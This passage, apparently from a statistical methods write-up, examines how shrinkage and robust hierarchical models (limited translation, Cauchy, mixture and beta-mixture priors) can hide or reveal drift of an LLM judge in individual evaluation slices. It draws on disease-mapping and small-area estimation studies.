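Lowering the alarm limit can correct for shrinkage when all slices have the same number of anchors, but it works less well when the numbers differ. Suppose τ² stays at 0.00056 and one slice has 400 anchors. Its standard error is 0.01 and its w is 0.85, so an observed drift of 0.05 becomes 0.043. The slice with 16 anchors and an observed drift of 0.15 still has an estimate of 0.031. The large slice now ranks first, although its observed drift is a third as big. Any slice with 400 anchors and an observed drift above about 0.035 would outrank the small one.

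This order is right if the developer wants to know where the evidence of drift is strongest, because the large slice's direct estimate is five standard errors from zero and the small slice's is three. But if the true drifts are 0.05 in the large slice and 0.15 in the small one, the list puts the less serious problem first. Lowering the alarm limit would not help, because the large slice would pass it first.

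Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, print a well-known dataset with such a reversal. Eight high schools in New Jersey each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test. These are the results for four of them, in test points:

| School | Direct estimate | Standard error | Shrinkage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
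| A | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6 |

School C had the lowest direct estimate of the eight schools, but because its standard error was large, shrinkage moved it further toward the mean and above school E. School A's apparent gain of 28 points shrank to 11, only one point more than school G's. The data contain no clear evidence that coaching worked better in one school than in another, so we can't tell which order is right. Shrinkage changed the ranking of the Salvadoran city even more, from first to twelfth.

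### Exceedance probability

A shrinkage estimate is the mean of a distribution of plausible drifts, and two slices with the same mean can differ greatly in uncertainty. The exceedance probability uses the whole distribution. It is the model's probability that a slice's true drift is above a stated limit c. In the normal model with known μ and τ,

P(θ > c, given the data) = Φ((m − c)/(s·√w))

where m is now the shrinkage estimate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

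For the drifting slice, m is 0.031 and s·√w is 0.021. The probability that its drift is above zero is 0.92, and the probability that it is above the alarm limit of 0.05 is 0.18. For a stable slice with a direct estimate of zero, the probability that the drift is above zero is 0.56. So the drifting slice stands out when the developer checks for any drift above zero, but its drift is unlikely under the model to be above the alarm limit.

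The probability of a drift above 0.05 depends much more on τ than the probability of a drift above zero. If τ were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the probability of a drift above zero would rise from 0.83 to 0.99, and the probability of a drift above 0.05 would rise from practically zero to 0.78. Since 40 slices give only a rough estimate of τ, a developer can put more trust in the probability of a drift above zero.

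These figures leave out the uncertainty in τ². In the one review in five where the estimate of τ² is zero, the simple formula fails, giving all 40 slices a probability of 1 if the overall mean is slightly positive and 0 if it is slightly negative. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids this.

With equal slices and a fixed τ², a rule based on exceedance probability is equivalent to a limit on the direct estimates. The table shows that limit for three rules, each raising an alarm when the probability of positive drift is above a cutoff:

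| Cutoff | Equivalent limit on the direct estimate | Chance of catching the drifting slice | False alarms per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 98% | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 91% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.133 | 63% | 0.15 |

When slices differ in size, their ranking by the probability that drift exceeds a limit depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.05, the slice with 400 anchors ranks slightly higher, with a probability of 0.22 compared with 0.18 for the small slice. At 0.07, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.03, so the small slice ranks first because its drift is much more uncertain.

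*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) applies a similar rule to health data. It uses software to group patients and a hierarchical normal model to estimate each group's benefit from an intervention. A group qualifies only if its benefit is likely enough to exceed a set threshold. This rule guards against acting on noise, but strong shrinkage would also exclude a small group with an unusually large benefit.

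### Simulated disease maps

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they map disease in small areas. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, tested how well shrinkage models find areas with truly raised risk. They used the 532 wards of Yorkshire, administrative areas with about 5,000 people each, and took the expected number of cases in each ward from earlier work on prostate cancer in men aged 45 to 64. They chose which wards had a raised risk and generated the cases at random, so they knew which wards the models should find.

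The researchers placed the raised risks in three patterns: five isolated wards, one cluster of four neighbouring wards, and twenty separate clusters. The risk in these wards was 1.5, 2 or 3 times the background rate. In the third pattern, it was somewhat lower relative to the regional average because so many wards were affected. The researchers also multiplied all expected counts by 1, 2, 4 or 10, which made 36 scenarios, and generated 100 datasets for each.

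Three models were fitted to the data. The standard one, BYM (Besag, York and Mollié), adds two normally distributed effects to the log risk. One pulls a ward's estimate toward those of its neighbours, and the other pulls it toward the overall mean. The second replaces the normal distribution for the neighbour effect with one that allows larger jumps between neighbouring wards. The third, a mixture model, sorts wards into a small number of risk classes and estimates one risk per class.

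With the BYM model, Richardson and colleagues flagged a ward if the probability that its relative risk exceeded 1 was above 0.8. The table shows the results for one of the five isolated wards. Its fourth column, which is not from the study, gives the estimate from the simple shrinkage formula, assuming that five of 532 wards have the raised risk and that the sampling variance is 1/(expected cases).

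| Expected cases | True relative risk | Average BYM estimate | Simple formula | Datasets in which the ward was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 30% |
| 11 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 21 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 76% |
| 54 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 74% |
| 11 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 98% |
| 21 | 3 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 100% |
| 54 | 3 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 100% |

With 21 expected cases and a doubled risk, the ward would have about 43 cases, an excess of more than four standard errors, but the average BYM estimate of its relative risk was only 1.12. When the true risk was 1.5, the estimate never rose above 1.05, even with 54 expected cases. The simple formula comes close to all of these values even though it ignores neighbours and treats the wards as equal in size. Most of the smoothing therefore seems to come from the mechanism derived above, in which a few outliers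 add too little to the overall variance.

The exceedance rule detected many raised risks that the estimates hid. An epidemiologist would probably ignore a relative risk of 1.12 on a map, but the rule flagged that ward in 76% of the datasets. Having neighbours with the same raised risk also helped. In the cluster of four, with about the same expected count and a doubled risk, the average estimate was 1.23 and the rule flagged 97% of the affected wards. With a risk of 1.5, the estimate was 1.05 and the rule flagged 53%.

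BYM's false-positive rate was between 3% and 10% with five isolated wards or one cluster, and between 1% and 3% with twenty clusters. Because almost every ward is normal, a rate of 8% can produce far more false flags than correct ones, although Richardson and colleagues call such rules specific. In the scenario with isolated wards, a doubled risk and counts multiplied by four, it means about 42 false flags and about three correct ones. With twenty clusters, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.7 was worthwhile. In one scenario, it raised the detection rate from 71% to 82% and the false-positive rate from 3% to 6%.

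The study did not test a rule based only on a ward's own count, but the error rates of such a rule are easy to calculate from the Poisson distribution. Flagging a ward with 21 expected cases whenever it has 29 or more gives a false-positive rate of about 7% and detects a doubled risk 99% of the time. BYM detected it 76% of the time, with an average false-positive rate of 8%. For a risk 1.5 times the expected level, a limit of 31 cases gives a false-positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of 61%, compared with 3% and 22% for BYM. The comparison is rough because BYM's false-positive rates are averages over wards of all sizes. But for an isolated ward with a known background rate, borrowing information from other wards appears to have made detection worse.

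The second model produced almost the same results as BYM. With 21 expected cases, its average estimate was 1.13 for a doubled risk and 1.98 for a tripled one. The mixture model tended to succeed or fail completely. It estimated a tripled risk at 2.91 and a doubled risk at 1.42, but a risk of 1.5 at only 1.01. It also needed a different rule, which flagged a ward if the probability of a relative risk above 1.5 was at least 5%. The rule's false-positive rate was at most 11% in the first two patterns but reached 52% with twenty clusters. Raising the cutoff to 40% reduced the rate to 7% or less. A developer who tunes such a rule on one pattern of drift could therefore get far too many false alarms when the pattern changes.

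Richardson and colleagues also note that the posterior mean is the best estimate only if the aim is to minimize squared error. To rank areas or show how widely the risks vary, the analyst should choose an estimate suited to that purpose. They regard the models' conservative estimates as an advantage because epidemiologists want to avoid false alarms. But they add that these methods have little power to detect small risks, and that most environmental risks are small.

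*Spatial Epidemiology* (Elliott and Wartenberg, 2004) reproduces two maps of adult leukaemia in the West Midlands of England. In the first, rates vary more than threefold between wards, with many extreme values in thinly populated rural areas. In the second, empirical Bayes smoothing has removed all of the extremes. Many of them were probably noise, but the smoothed map cannot show whether any were real. The Yorkshire simulations are better evidence because the true risks were known.

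### From disease maps to judges

Applying these results to reward drift is an inference. Both problems involve noisy estimates for many small groups, a few of which may differ from the rest, and the normal model shrinks outliers toward the mean for the same mathematical reason. But Richardson and colleagues worked with case counts, while judge drift is a difference between scores. Wards also have neighbours on a map, whereas a developer would have to decide which slices count as neighbours. A typical evaluation has far fewer slices than Yorkshire has wards, so by the formula for w, a drift of the same number of standard errors would be shrunk less.

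No published experiment appears to have tested the inference directly, though the closest studies of language-model judges address related questions. A suitable test would use anchors with human scores, change the judge in only one slice, and compare how often the direct and shrinkage estimates detect the change at the same false-alarm rate.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction to a judge's confidence carries over from one subject area to another. Several judges looked reasonably well calibrated when all areas were combined, although their calibration differed substantially between areas. This supports the concern that combined figures can hide local errors, but the paper covers complete pooling and differences between areas, not shrinkage or changes over time. Two of its datasets also have only automatic labels.

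*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling for language-model evaluations, mainly to make estimates more stable when some items have more data than others. It pools items within a single model-task combination and uses the results to decide when to stop collecting data. A developer who extended this approach to slices could stop collecting data too early. In the 40-slice example, shrinkage reduces the standard deviation for the drifting slice from 0.05 to 0.021, so a rule that stops at a given precision would stop sooner. The 95% interval at that point would run from −0.01 to 0.07 and miss the true drift of 0.15.

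Emmenegger and colleagues warn that shrinkage may make conclusions about any single task unreliable, but they did not measure how often it hides an outlying task. Li knew of no earlier sequential test that uses human-scored anchors to detect a changed judge, so it is unsurprising that no one has studied shrinkage within slices.

### Fewer false alarms

The main argument for shrinkage is that when a direct estimate is extreme, the cause is usually chance. Wolbers and colleagues describe the same difficulty in clinical trials, where subgroup estimates are imprecise and numerous, and readers tend to overinterpret the most extreme ones. Hospital ratings have had the same problem. According to *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007), critics of an early government system objected that it labelled a predetermined number of hospitals as having quality problems, even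 if their excess deaths could be due to chance. A developer who investigates the five worst slices at every review, whatever their estimates, would make the same mistake.

Statisticians often handle many simultaneous tests by demanding stronger evidence from each one. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model usually makes such corrections unnecessary. The model shrinks the estimates toward each other, whereas conventional corrections only widen the intervals around them.

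Their algebra shows why this produces fewer false claims. For two slices with the same standard error, shrinkage multiplies the difference between their estimates by w, but the standard deviation of that difference only by √w. The ratio of the two, which determines statistical significance, is therefore multiplied by √w. With w at 0.18, a difference of three standard errors becomes one of 1.3. The correction weakens as the slices differ more clearly, until it almost disappears.

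Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on the eight schools. They drew the true effects from a normal distribution, generated noisy estimates, and compared every pair of schools. With a standard deviation of 5 points between the true effects, the conventional analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations. The Bayesian analysis did so in 5%. The results for individual comparisons were:

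| Spread of true effects | Analysis | Significant comparisons | Of these, correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Conventional | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Bayesian | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Conventional | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Bayesian | 3% | 96% |

The Bayesian claims were more reliable but far fewer. With the smaller spread, the conventional analysis made correct claims about 4.4% of all pairs and the Bayesian analysis about 0.4%, so shrinkage lost roughly nine in ten correct claims. With the larger spread, it lost about seven in ten. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that making comparisons more reliable means claiming confidence in fewer of them. This seems hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that shrinkage does not reduce the power to detect true differences the way many traditional corrections do.

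In other cases shrinkage does detect more. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across American states, which differ substantially, the hierarchical model supported more confident claims than a conventional correction did. They also analysed an infant health programme that appeared to help at all eight of its sites. After they divided the children by birth weight, none of the hierarchical model's 95% intervals came close to including zero, while four of the Bonferroni intervals included it. For judge drift, the first example corresponds to large differences among many slices and the second to a shift that affects all of them, so neither resembles one drifting slice among 39 stable ones.

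The simulations also gave the hierarchical model an advantage, because the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. The argument for shrinkage is weaker if most slices have no drift and one has a lot. Gelman and colleagues reject the usual focus on false positives partly because they think true effects in social science are almost never exactly zero. They accept that exact zeros can make sense in genetics, where a few real effects may be hidden among a very large number of null ones.

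Judge drift could affect every slice or only some. Replacing the judge with a new version probably resembles the social science case, with scores shifting at least slightly in every slice. If a developer changes only the judge's instructions for medical requests, the true drift in unrelated slices is exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues also worry about what they call errors of magnitude, such as reporting a large effect as near zero. An estimate of 0.03 for a slice that has drifted by 0.15 is such an error.

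A higher alarm limit can suppress false alarms without shrinkage. If the developer re-estimates τ² at each review of the 40 slices and keeps the limit of 0.05, shrinkage reduces false alarms from about six per review to roughly one every eight reviews, but it also lowers the chance of catching the drifting slice from 98% to about 25%. A fixed limit of 0.137 on the direct estimates would cause about as many false alarms and catch the slice about 60% of the time. The fixed limit does better partly because, under shrinkage, chance variation among the stable slices changes the estimate of τ², and so the effective limit, from one review to the next. Shrinkage still gives more accurate estimates for the stable slices, and a prior that allows occasional large drifts can keep much of that benefit while shrinking outliers less.

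## Models that allow for outlying slices

Under the normal model, a moderately outlying slice is shrunk too much, while an extreme one causes the other slices to be shrunk too little. A drift of 0.15 in one of 40 slices barely raises the estimate of τ², so the model shrinks that slice's estimate to 0.031. A drift of 0.60 raises τ² so much that the data weight w goes from 0.18 to 0.78 in every slice. The drifting slice's estimate is then 0.47, but the 39 stable slices are shrunk much less than before, and four or five of them exceed the alarm limit of 0.05 by chance.

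Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa (2021), in *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation*, prove that if one direct estimate goes to infinity while the others stay fixed, every shrinkage estimate returns to its direct estimate, so shrinkage no longer helps any slice. Datta and Lahiri (1995), in *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Estimation of Small Area Characteristics*, describe the same effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, some shrinkage always remains, because even the largest possible drift gives a w of 0.91.

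Statisticians have developed some remedies that limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate, and others that replace the normal distribution of true drifts with one that allows occasional large values.

### Capping the movement

Efron and Morris proposed the simplest remedy, the limited translation rule. The analyst shrinks as usual but never moves an estimate further than a fixed distance C from the direct estimate. For a slice above the mean,

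limited estimate = y − min[C, (1 − w)·(y − μ)]

and the rule works the same way in the other direction for a slice below it. Ordinary shrinkage moves the drifting slice in the 40-slice example by 0.119, from 0.15 to 0.031. With a cap of one standard error, it can move by only 0.05, so the estimate is 0.10.

In their baseball data, Efron and Morris used a cap of 0.68 standard deviations. It lowered the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 times that of the direct estimate to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the savings in total error. Roberto Clemente's estimate rose from 0.290 to 0.351, very close to his later average of 0.346. But the cap made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, whose early average of 0.178 was bad luck. His estimate fell from 0.244 to 0.218, and he went on to hit 0.316. Over all 18 players, the capped estimates had a third of the direct estimates'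 squared error, which was slightly more than the uncapped estimates had. A looser cap, designed to keep 90% of the savings, gave a lower squared error than either the 0.68 cap or no cap.

Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, write the rule as a weighted average:

limited estimate = ρ·(shrinkage estimate) + (1 − ρ)·y, with ρ = min(1, c/|z|)

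Here z is the slice's distance from the overall mean, in standard deviations of that distance, and c sets the cap. The further out a slice lies, the less weight the rule gives to the shrinkage estimate. They extend the rule to several measurements at once, which would suit a judge that scores correctness and verbosity separately.

They also calculate the share of the savings lost to the cap if the normal model is right, which depends only on c and the number of measurements. In the 40-slice example, a cap of one standard error corresponds to a c of about 1.1 and loses about 12% of the savings. But with w and μ fixed and C in standard errors, the cap limits the expected squared error of any slice, even an outlying one, to at most 1 + C² squared standard errors. This bound is 2 here, compared with an expected squared error of 5.8 for the drifting slice under ordinary shrinkage.

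When w is below one half, an alarm limit of 0.05 on the capped estimates is equivalent to a limit of 0.10 on the direct estimates. The alarm therefore catches the drifting slice 84% of the time, as it did with the structured regression described earlier, which also subtracted 0.05 from large estimates. The cap protects smaller slices less. With four anchors, one standard error is 0.10, so a direct estimate of 0.15 can still shrink to 0.05.

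### Heavy-tailed slice effects

A normal distribution with a τ of 0.024 treats a true drift of 0.15 as practically impossible. Datta and Lahiri's remedy is to give each slice its own variance:

θ | λ ~ N(μ, λτ²)

where λ is a positive random number, drawn separately for each slice. Averaging over λ produces a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. The t-distributions are one family of this kind, and the Cauchy distribution is the heaviest-tailed of those in common use. For a given λ, the data weight is

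w(λ) = λτ²/(λτ² + s²)

When a slice's direct estimate is far from μ, a large λ for that slice becomes more plausible, so the model gives more weight to that slice's own data but not to the other slices' data. As the direct estimate moves further from μ, the slice's shrinkage estimate converges to it, while the model still shrinks the other slices' estimates toward μ.

Suppose the true drifts follow a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with half of them within 0.01 of zero. About 4% would then be larger than 0.15 in either direction. If the standard error is 0.05, a direct estimate of 0.15 shrinks by 0.07, to 0.080, while one of 0.30 shrinks by only 0.02, to 0.28.

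The analyst has to choose how heavy the tails are, which for a t-distribution means choosing the degrees of freedom. Lower values give heavier tails. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal, 2018) cites Bell and Huang's argument that in practice the data contain little information about this number. Bell and Huang therefore tried several fixed values instead of estimating it.

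### A mixture of ordinary and outlying slices

Chakraborty and colleagues avoid choosing the degrees of freedom by assuming two kinds of area. In the notation used here, with m for the regression's prediction and ε for the share of outlying slices,

with probability 1 − ε: θ ~ N(m, A₁)

with probability ε: θ ~ N(m, A₂), where A₂ > A₁

The model for basket trials had the same form, but there the analyst fixed the second distribution in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate ε and both variances from the data. Let f₁ and f₂ be the densities of y under the two kinds of slice, which are normal with mean m and variances A₁ + s² and A₂ + s². The probability that a slice is outlying, given its direct estimate, is

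π = ε·f₂/[ε·f₂ + (1 − ε)·f₁]

and the estimate is

m + [(1 − π)·w₁ + π·w₂]·(y − m), with w₁ = A₁/(A₁ + s²) and w₂ = A₂/(A₂ + s²)

A slice whose direct estimate is near the prediction has a small π and shrinks by the ordinary amount, while one far from it has a π close to 1 and keeps most of its direct estimate.

They applied the model to poverty rates in 3,141 American counties, with food stamp participation as the only predictor. The normal model estimated a single variance of 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The mixture put about 93% of the counties in a group with a standard deviation of 2.3 points and the other 7% in a group with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The estimates for most counties therefore shrank more than under the normal model, and those for the unusual counties shrank less. Only 40 counties had a probability above 0.9 of being outlying. The true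 poverty rates are unknown, so these data cannot show which estimates were more accurate.

Their simulations can. They generated 100 datasets for each setting, with sampling variances from 0.5 to 5. In one setting, 80% of the areas had true effects with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 20% had a standard deviation of 5. These were the average squared errors:

| Areas | Kind of area | Normal model | Mixture |
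|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ordinary | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| 100 | outlying | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 | ordinary | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | outlying | 4.03 | 3.28 |

When all the true effects came from one normal distribution, the two models were almost equally accurate. Using the mixture therefore loses little accuracy when there are no outliers, at least with 100 areas or more. When there are outliers, the mixture mostly improves the estimates for the ordinary areas. The direct estimates would have had an average squared error of 2.75 over all areas. If the sampling variances were similar in both groups, the direct estimates for the outlying areas were more accurate than those from either model. The simulation also had far more outliers than there would be if a judge drifted in one slice of 40.

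### Large and moderate drift under a mixture

The formulas are easy to apply to the 40-slice example. Suppose that 95% of slices have exactly zero drift and the other 5% have drifts drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. A direct estimate of 0.15 then has a density of 0.222 if the slice is stable and 4.03 if it has drifted (leaving out a factor that both share). The probability that the drift is real is

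0.05 × 4.03/(0.05 × 4.03 + 0.95 × 0.222) = 0.49

If the drift is real, w₂ is 0.0225/0.025 = 0.9, so the estimate is 0.49 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.066. This is above the alarm limit and more than twice the normal model's 0.031.

For a direct estimate of 0.10, the probability falls to 0.09 and the estimate to 0.008. The normal model gives 0.011 if the largest drift among the 40 slices is 0.10. The table compares the remedies for other values. The normal and capped columns use the average estimate of τ² when one slice has drifted by the observed amount, and the Cauchy column uses the distribution described above.

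| Direct estimate | Normal | Cap of one standard error | Cauchy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 0.15 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.150 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| 0.30 | 0.146 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.270 |

The mixture preserves large drift but shrinks moderate drift heavily. Under this model, a direct estimate of 0.10 is probably noise, because 95% of slices are stable and an estimate two standard errors from zero is not very unusual among them. The mixture model in Richardson and colleagues' disease-mapping study similarly found tripled risks but almost erased risks raised by half. The comparison with the normal model also depends on τ². A normal model with the same overall variance as this mixture, 0.05 × 0.15² = 0.0011, would have a w of 0.31 and shrink 0.10 to 0.031, nearly four times the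 mixture's estimate.

With equal slices and fixed settings, the mixture estimate always rises with the direct estimate, so an alarm limit of 0.05 on the mixture estimates gives exactly the same alarms as a limit of 0.142 on the direct estimates. Either limit catches a true drift of 0.15 about 56% of the time and a true drift of 0.10 only 20% of the time, with about one false alarm every 12 reviews. The mixture model is useful because it gives a more realistic estimate of the drift and adjusts the limit automatically for slices with different numbers of anchors.

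The result is sensitive to the assumed share of outlying slices. For a direct estimate of 0.15:

| Assumed share | Probability that the drift is real | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| 2.5% | 0.32 | 0.043 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.090 |

The true share of outlying slices in the example is one in 40, or 2.5%. A developer who assumed that share would get an estimate below the alarm limit. The assumed size of the outlying drifts affects the estimate much less. If their standard deviation is 0.10 or 0.30 instead of 0.15, the estimate is 0.056 or 0.060.

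### Adjusting the robustness automatically

A developer who doesn't know whether there are outliers might prefer a method that behaves like the normal model unless the data call for something else. Kurisu and colleagues designed theirs to do this. It multiplies the usual movement toward the prediction by a factor r(y) that shrinks as the slice moves further out:

estimate = y − r(y)·(1 − w)·(y − m)

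r(y) = c·exp[−γ(y − m)²/(2(A + s²))]

The constant c depends on γ and on A + s². When γ is zero, r is 1 for every slice and the method is ordinary empirical Bayes. When γ is positive, an extreme slice has an r near zero and keeps its direct estimate. A positive γ also reduces the influence of extreme slices on the estimates of A and the regression coefficients, so one outlier no longer stops the others from shrinking.

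The method calculates a variance for each slice's estimate and chooses the γ that minimizes the sum of these variances. Kurisu and colleagues prove that if the normal model is correct, the probability of choosing γ = 0 approaches 1 as the number of areas grows. If there are outliers, the probability of choosing a positive γ approaches 1, but the proof requires the outliers to be well separated from the other areas.

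They tested the method on 2,000 simulated datasets of 100 areas each. With normally distributed effects, it chose zero every time and matched ordinary empirical Bayes, with an average squared error of 0.487. When about 5% of the areas were outliers, its error was 0.620, compared with 0.906 for empirical Bayes and an expected 1.04 for the direct estimates. Its 95% intervals were about 10% shorter than those of empirical Bayes and contained the true value 96% of the time. The outliers lay an average of ten units from the rest, or between seven and 22 standard errors, depending on the area. In the 40-slice example, seven standard errors is a drift of 0.35. The published errors are averages over all areas, so they do not show how well the method estimated the outliers.

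Kurisu and colleagues found both problems with the normal model when they estimated the density of violent crime in 2,826 local towns in Tokyo. The estimate of the variance A was 231.5 under the normal model and 11.65 under the robust method. Because of its inflated variance, the normal model shrank the estimates for ordinary towns less, yet it still pulled those for the towns with the highest counts far below their direct estimates. The robust method left the estimates for those high-count towns almost unchanged, but the true values are unknown, as with the poverty data.

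If one slice out of 40 drifts by 0.15, the method would probably give the same estimate for that slice as the normal model, about 0.03. A rough calculation with average values, measuring drift in standard errors, gives a γ of zero, which reduces the method to the normal model. A positive γ starts to give a smaller total variance only when the drift reaches about five standard errors, or 0.25.

The constant c also changes with the scale of the scores, and the proofs require A + s² to exceed about 0.008. In the 40-slice example, where scores run from 0 to 1, the sum is 0.003. On that scale, a γ of 0.2 would push stable slices past the mean and give some of them negative variances. A developer can avoid this by expressing the scores in percentage points before fitting the model, although the choice of scale still affects the estimates somewhat.

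### What 40 slices reveal about rare drift

A mixture fitted to the 40-slice data has a similar threshold. Analysts often judge whether a more complicated model is worthwhile by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), under which each extra parameter must raise twice the log-likelihood by the logarithm of the number of units. Adding a second group of slices to the normal model takes two more parameters, the share ε and the variance A₂, so the rise must be 2·ln 40 = 7.4. A single drift of 0.15 produces a rise close to zero, because one normal distribution with a slightly larger variance fits the data about as well. The rise reaches 7.4 only at a drift of about 0.25. The mixture's higher estimate for the drifting slice in the worked example therefore comes from the assumed 5% share and the assumed spread, neither of which could have been estimated from the 40 slices.

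Forty slices may include none of the rare kind. If 5% of slices drift on average, there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 does, and if 2.5% drift, the chance is 36%. Even if exactly one of the 40 has clearly drifted, the estimated share is 2.5% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Researchers in other fields have had more data when applying such models. The examples in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) contain between 230 and 15,455 cases, and the largest is a brain-imaging study.

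With so few slices, an apparently neutral prior can strongly affect the result. Chakraborty and colleagues give the mixing share a uniform prior between 0 and 1. This prior implies only a 5% probability that fewer than one slice in 20 is outlying, which is the case that matters most for judge drift. Data from thousands of counties can outweigh the prior, but data from 40 slices may not. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform prior if past experience shows how common outliers are. A developer could base the new prior on drift from earlier judge updates, if those updates were similar to the current one.

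The problem is worse in small slices. With four anchors, the standard error is 0.10, so a direct estimate of 0.15 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The 5% mixture then gives a probability of 0.06 that the drift is real and shrinks the estimate to 0.006. In a slice of this size, the direct estimate would have to be about 0.32 for that probability to reach one half.

### Beta mixtures for pass/fail data

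For a judge that only passes or fails outputs, the natural mixture combines several beta distributions. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use one in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* to evaluate AI systems when each task can be run only a few times. Their model extends the beta-binomial model described earlier by drawing each task's success rate from a weighted average of H beta distributions instead of one. They estimate the weights and the shape of each beta distribution by maximum likelihood and use the BIC to choose H from one to four.

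Their main test used tasks with 80 recorded trials each. They fitted the model to five trials per task and predicted, among other things, how often a system would succeed in all of 60 attempts. The simple alternative was to treat each task's observed success rate as its true probability. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, over that measure and a second one based on at least one success:

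| Dataset | Tasks per benchmark | Observed rates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (mathematics) | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Math (mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The gain came mostly from pooling rather than from having several components. The BIC chose a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, including every GPQA fit with five trials. On the two mathematics datasets, which have about as many tasks as the example has slices, it did so in 98% and 93% of fits, even though some used as many as 80 trials per task. On GPQA, 75% of the fits with at least 35 trials per task had two or more components. Tironi and colleagues acknowledge that the BIC may not be the best criterion for choosing the number of components.

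They also note that a mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so n trials per task can identify it only if 3H − 1 is no larger than n. Four anchors per slice therefore cannot identify even two components, however many slices there are. Sixteen anchors could in principle identify five, but the estimates from 40 slices would be very imprecise.

A developer can still fix the components in advance. The earlier example used a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 38 for the rate at which anchors move from fail to pass, which gave an estimate of 0.107 for a slice where four of 16 had moved. Suppose instead that this distribution describes 95% of slices and that the other 5% follow a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 6, whose mean is 0.25. The same slice then has a 0.30 probability of belonging to the second group, and its estimate rises to 0.150.

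In a second application, Tironi and colleagues estimated how much a model's accuracy varies between different wordings of a prompt. With 300 observed answers per dataset on the benchmark MMLU, they estimated the distribution of accuracies with an error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a standard method that also used only the answers. The improvement was largest for the best and worst prompts. But estimating how many prompts do badly is easier than identifying them. A developer could learn from such a model that about 5% of slices have probably drifted without learning which ones.

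### Outliers caused by bad scores

All of these remedies assume that an extreme direct estimate reflects real drift, but it could also come from a data error. In an audit of 16 outputs, recording one human score as 0 instead of 1 raises the slice's average gap by 0.0625, which is more than the alarm limit. With anchors, a wrong human score cancels out of the drift estimate, but a technical failure can still produce an extreme estimate, for example if the software records a missing judge score as zero.

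Bell and Huang pointed out that the two kinds of outlier call for opposite treatment. The developer should trust the direct estimate if the true drift is unusual, but the prediction from the other slices if the sampling error is unusual. The slice's average alone does not show which has happened. Ghosh, Myung and Moura note in *Robust Bayesian small area estimation* that Bell and Huang used t-distributions for either the slice effects or the sampling errors. A heavy-tailed distribution for slice effects leads the model to count an unusual sampling error as drift, while one for sampling errors can lead it to dismiss real drift as sampling error.

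The changes on individual items can help show whether a slice's average change comes from a few faulty records. Suppose a slice has an average change of 0.15 on its 16 anchors. If every anchor rose by about 0.15, one bad score cannot explain the average. If three anchors rose by 0.80 and the other 13 did not change, the average is the same, but three faulty records could account for it. In *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation*, Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal (2019) model item-level errors with a mixture of normal distributions, which reduces the influence of extreme items on the slice's estimate.

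Such a model could also hide real drift, because a judge may become more lenient only toward certain outputs, such as very long ones. The three anchors that rose by 0.80 might be the only long outputs in the slice. A developer can check this by reading those three outputs and running the judge on them again, which takes far less work than collecting new human scores for the whole slice.

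## Watching slices over time

The models described so far use a single review, but a developer who repeats the review every month can also compare each slice with its own past and with the trend that all slices share. Suppose an update to the judge raises scores by 0.06 in most slices and by 0.21 in Swahili. Averaging over 40 slices estimates the common rise precisely enough to subtract it, with a standard error of about 0.008, which leaves an extra rise of about 0.15 in Swahili. Swahili's earlier results also show how much its estimate moves from month to month when nothing has changed.

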